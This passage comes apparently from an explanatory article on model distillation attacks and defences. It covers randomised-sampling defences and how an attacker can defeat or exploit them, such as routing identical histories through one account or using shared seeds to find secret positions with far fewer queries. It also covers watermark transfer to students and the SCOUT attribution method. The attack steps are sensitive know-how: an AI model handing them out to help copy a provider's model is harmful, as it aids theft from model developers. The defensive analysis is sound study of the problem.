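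|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students still kept more than half of the improvement in every case. In a test with image generators, the protection depended heavily on how strongly the provider linked the accounts. With perfect sorting and fully shared noise, a common measure of image error (lower is better) rose from 8.5 to 29.8 for the larger teacher. With 70% sorting accuracy and 70% shared noise, it rose only to 9.2.

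Diao and colleagues' theorem for prompts of different kinds improves on ordinary sampling only if the attacker has more accounts than buckets of prompts. The language experiments used between 7,500 and 20,000 buckets, so the theorem doesn't explain their results. The theorem also implies that an attacker interested in many subjects is harder to stop.

A learner who follows Liu and Moitra's method can keep the samples for each history independent by sending all repetitions of that history through the same account. Samples for similar histories on other accounts may still share seeds, but this doesn't affect the accuracy of the individual estimates, and adding up their failure probabilities in the proof doesn't require independence. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could group similar prompts by account, though they expect the buckets to be hard to discover. An attacker who groups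 only identical histories doesn't need to discover the buckets.

Shared randomness can even help an attacker. In the noisy parity attack with random histories, suppose the learner sends the original history and its 100 variants from 101 different accounts, and all of them fall into the same bucket. If a variant's flipped position is not secret, the variant and the original have the same output probabilities and the same seed, so their replies always agree. If the position is secret, the replies disagree half the time. A single disagreement proves that a position is secret, and 14 rounds find all the secret positions with more than 99% probability. The attack takes about 1,400 queries instead of 30,000. Statisticians use the same technique, called common random numbers, to compare two systems with fewer samples.

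### Watermarks

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider hides in a model's text. In a common design, a secret key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" for the next token, and the model slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green. If the share in watermarked text is 60%, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 600 green tokens, more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected in ordinary text.

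A student trained on such text can learn the pattern. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that traces of a watermark remain detectable in a student even when only a small fraction of its training data was watermarked. Detecting a weaker pattern requires more text. If 51% of the student's tokens are green, the provider needs about 62,500 tokens to get a result five standard deviations above chance.

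Watermarking works particularly well against the kind of copying the theory describes, because the learner copies the watermark along with the rest of the distribution. If the copy is within 0.01 of the watermarked model in total variation distance, the probability that any test on a single text gives a positive result differs by at most 0.01 between the two models. The attacker can remove the watermark only by moving away from the copied distribution, for instance by paraphrasing the outputs.

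A watermark does not prevent copying, however, and this design doesn't hide the last layer either. Boyle and colleagues note that an attacker can force the same seed for many prompts when the seed depends only on tokens. If every prompt ends with the same token, the watermark adds the same vector to each prompt's logits, which adds at most one dimension to the space they span.

### Identifying the teacher later

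Providers can also look for similarities that they did not plant. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, introduce SCOUT, which needs only text from the suspected student and from several possible teachers. It replaces each word with its part of speech, then counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as "determiner, adjective, noun", to profile each possible teacher's typical sentence structures.

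The program then measures how close the student's answers are to each profile. Some teachers write much like the others, so SCOUT compares each distance with the distances between the teachers themselves. Suppose the student is 0.30 from teacher A and 0.35 from teacher B. If other teachers are typically 0.32 from A and 0.45 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, the scores are −0.4 and −2. Although the student is slightly closer to A, SCOUT picks B because the student is unusually close to it. If no candidate stands out, the program doesn't pick one.

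Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had trained these models further, in ten cases without any new R1 answers. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. An earlier classifier based on the same kind of patterns identified R1 for 9 of the 12 with mathematical prompts but only 1 with conversational ones. Another method, which compares the student with a version from before the distillation, identified R1 for all 12 with mathematical prompts. To test what happens if an auditor picks the wrong version, the researchers also gave this method one from after the distillation, and it then identified R1 for only 3.

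The 12 models share one teacher and two parents, so they are weaker evidence than 12 unrelated cases would be. SCOUT also has trouble distinguishing candidates with similar writing styles, such as successive versions of the same model. If it finds no match, the student may still have been trained on the teacher's answers, since later training could have hidden the signs. A match shows that the student's writing resembles the teacher's, but the developer could have trained it on answers that other people had published, without querying the teacher's API.
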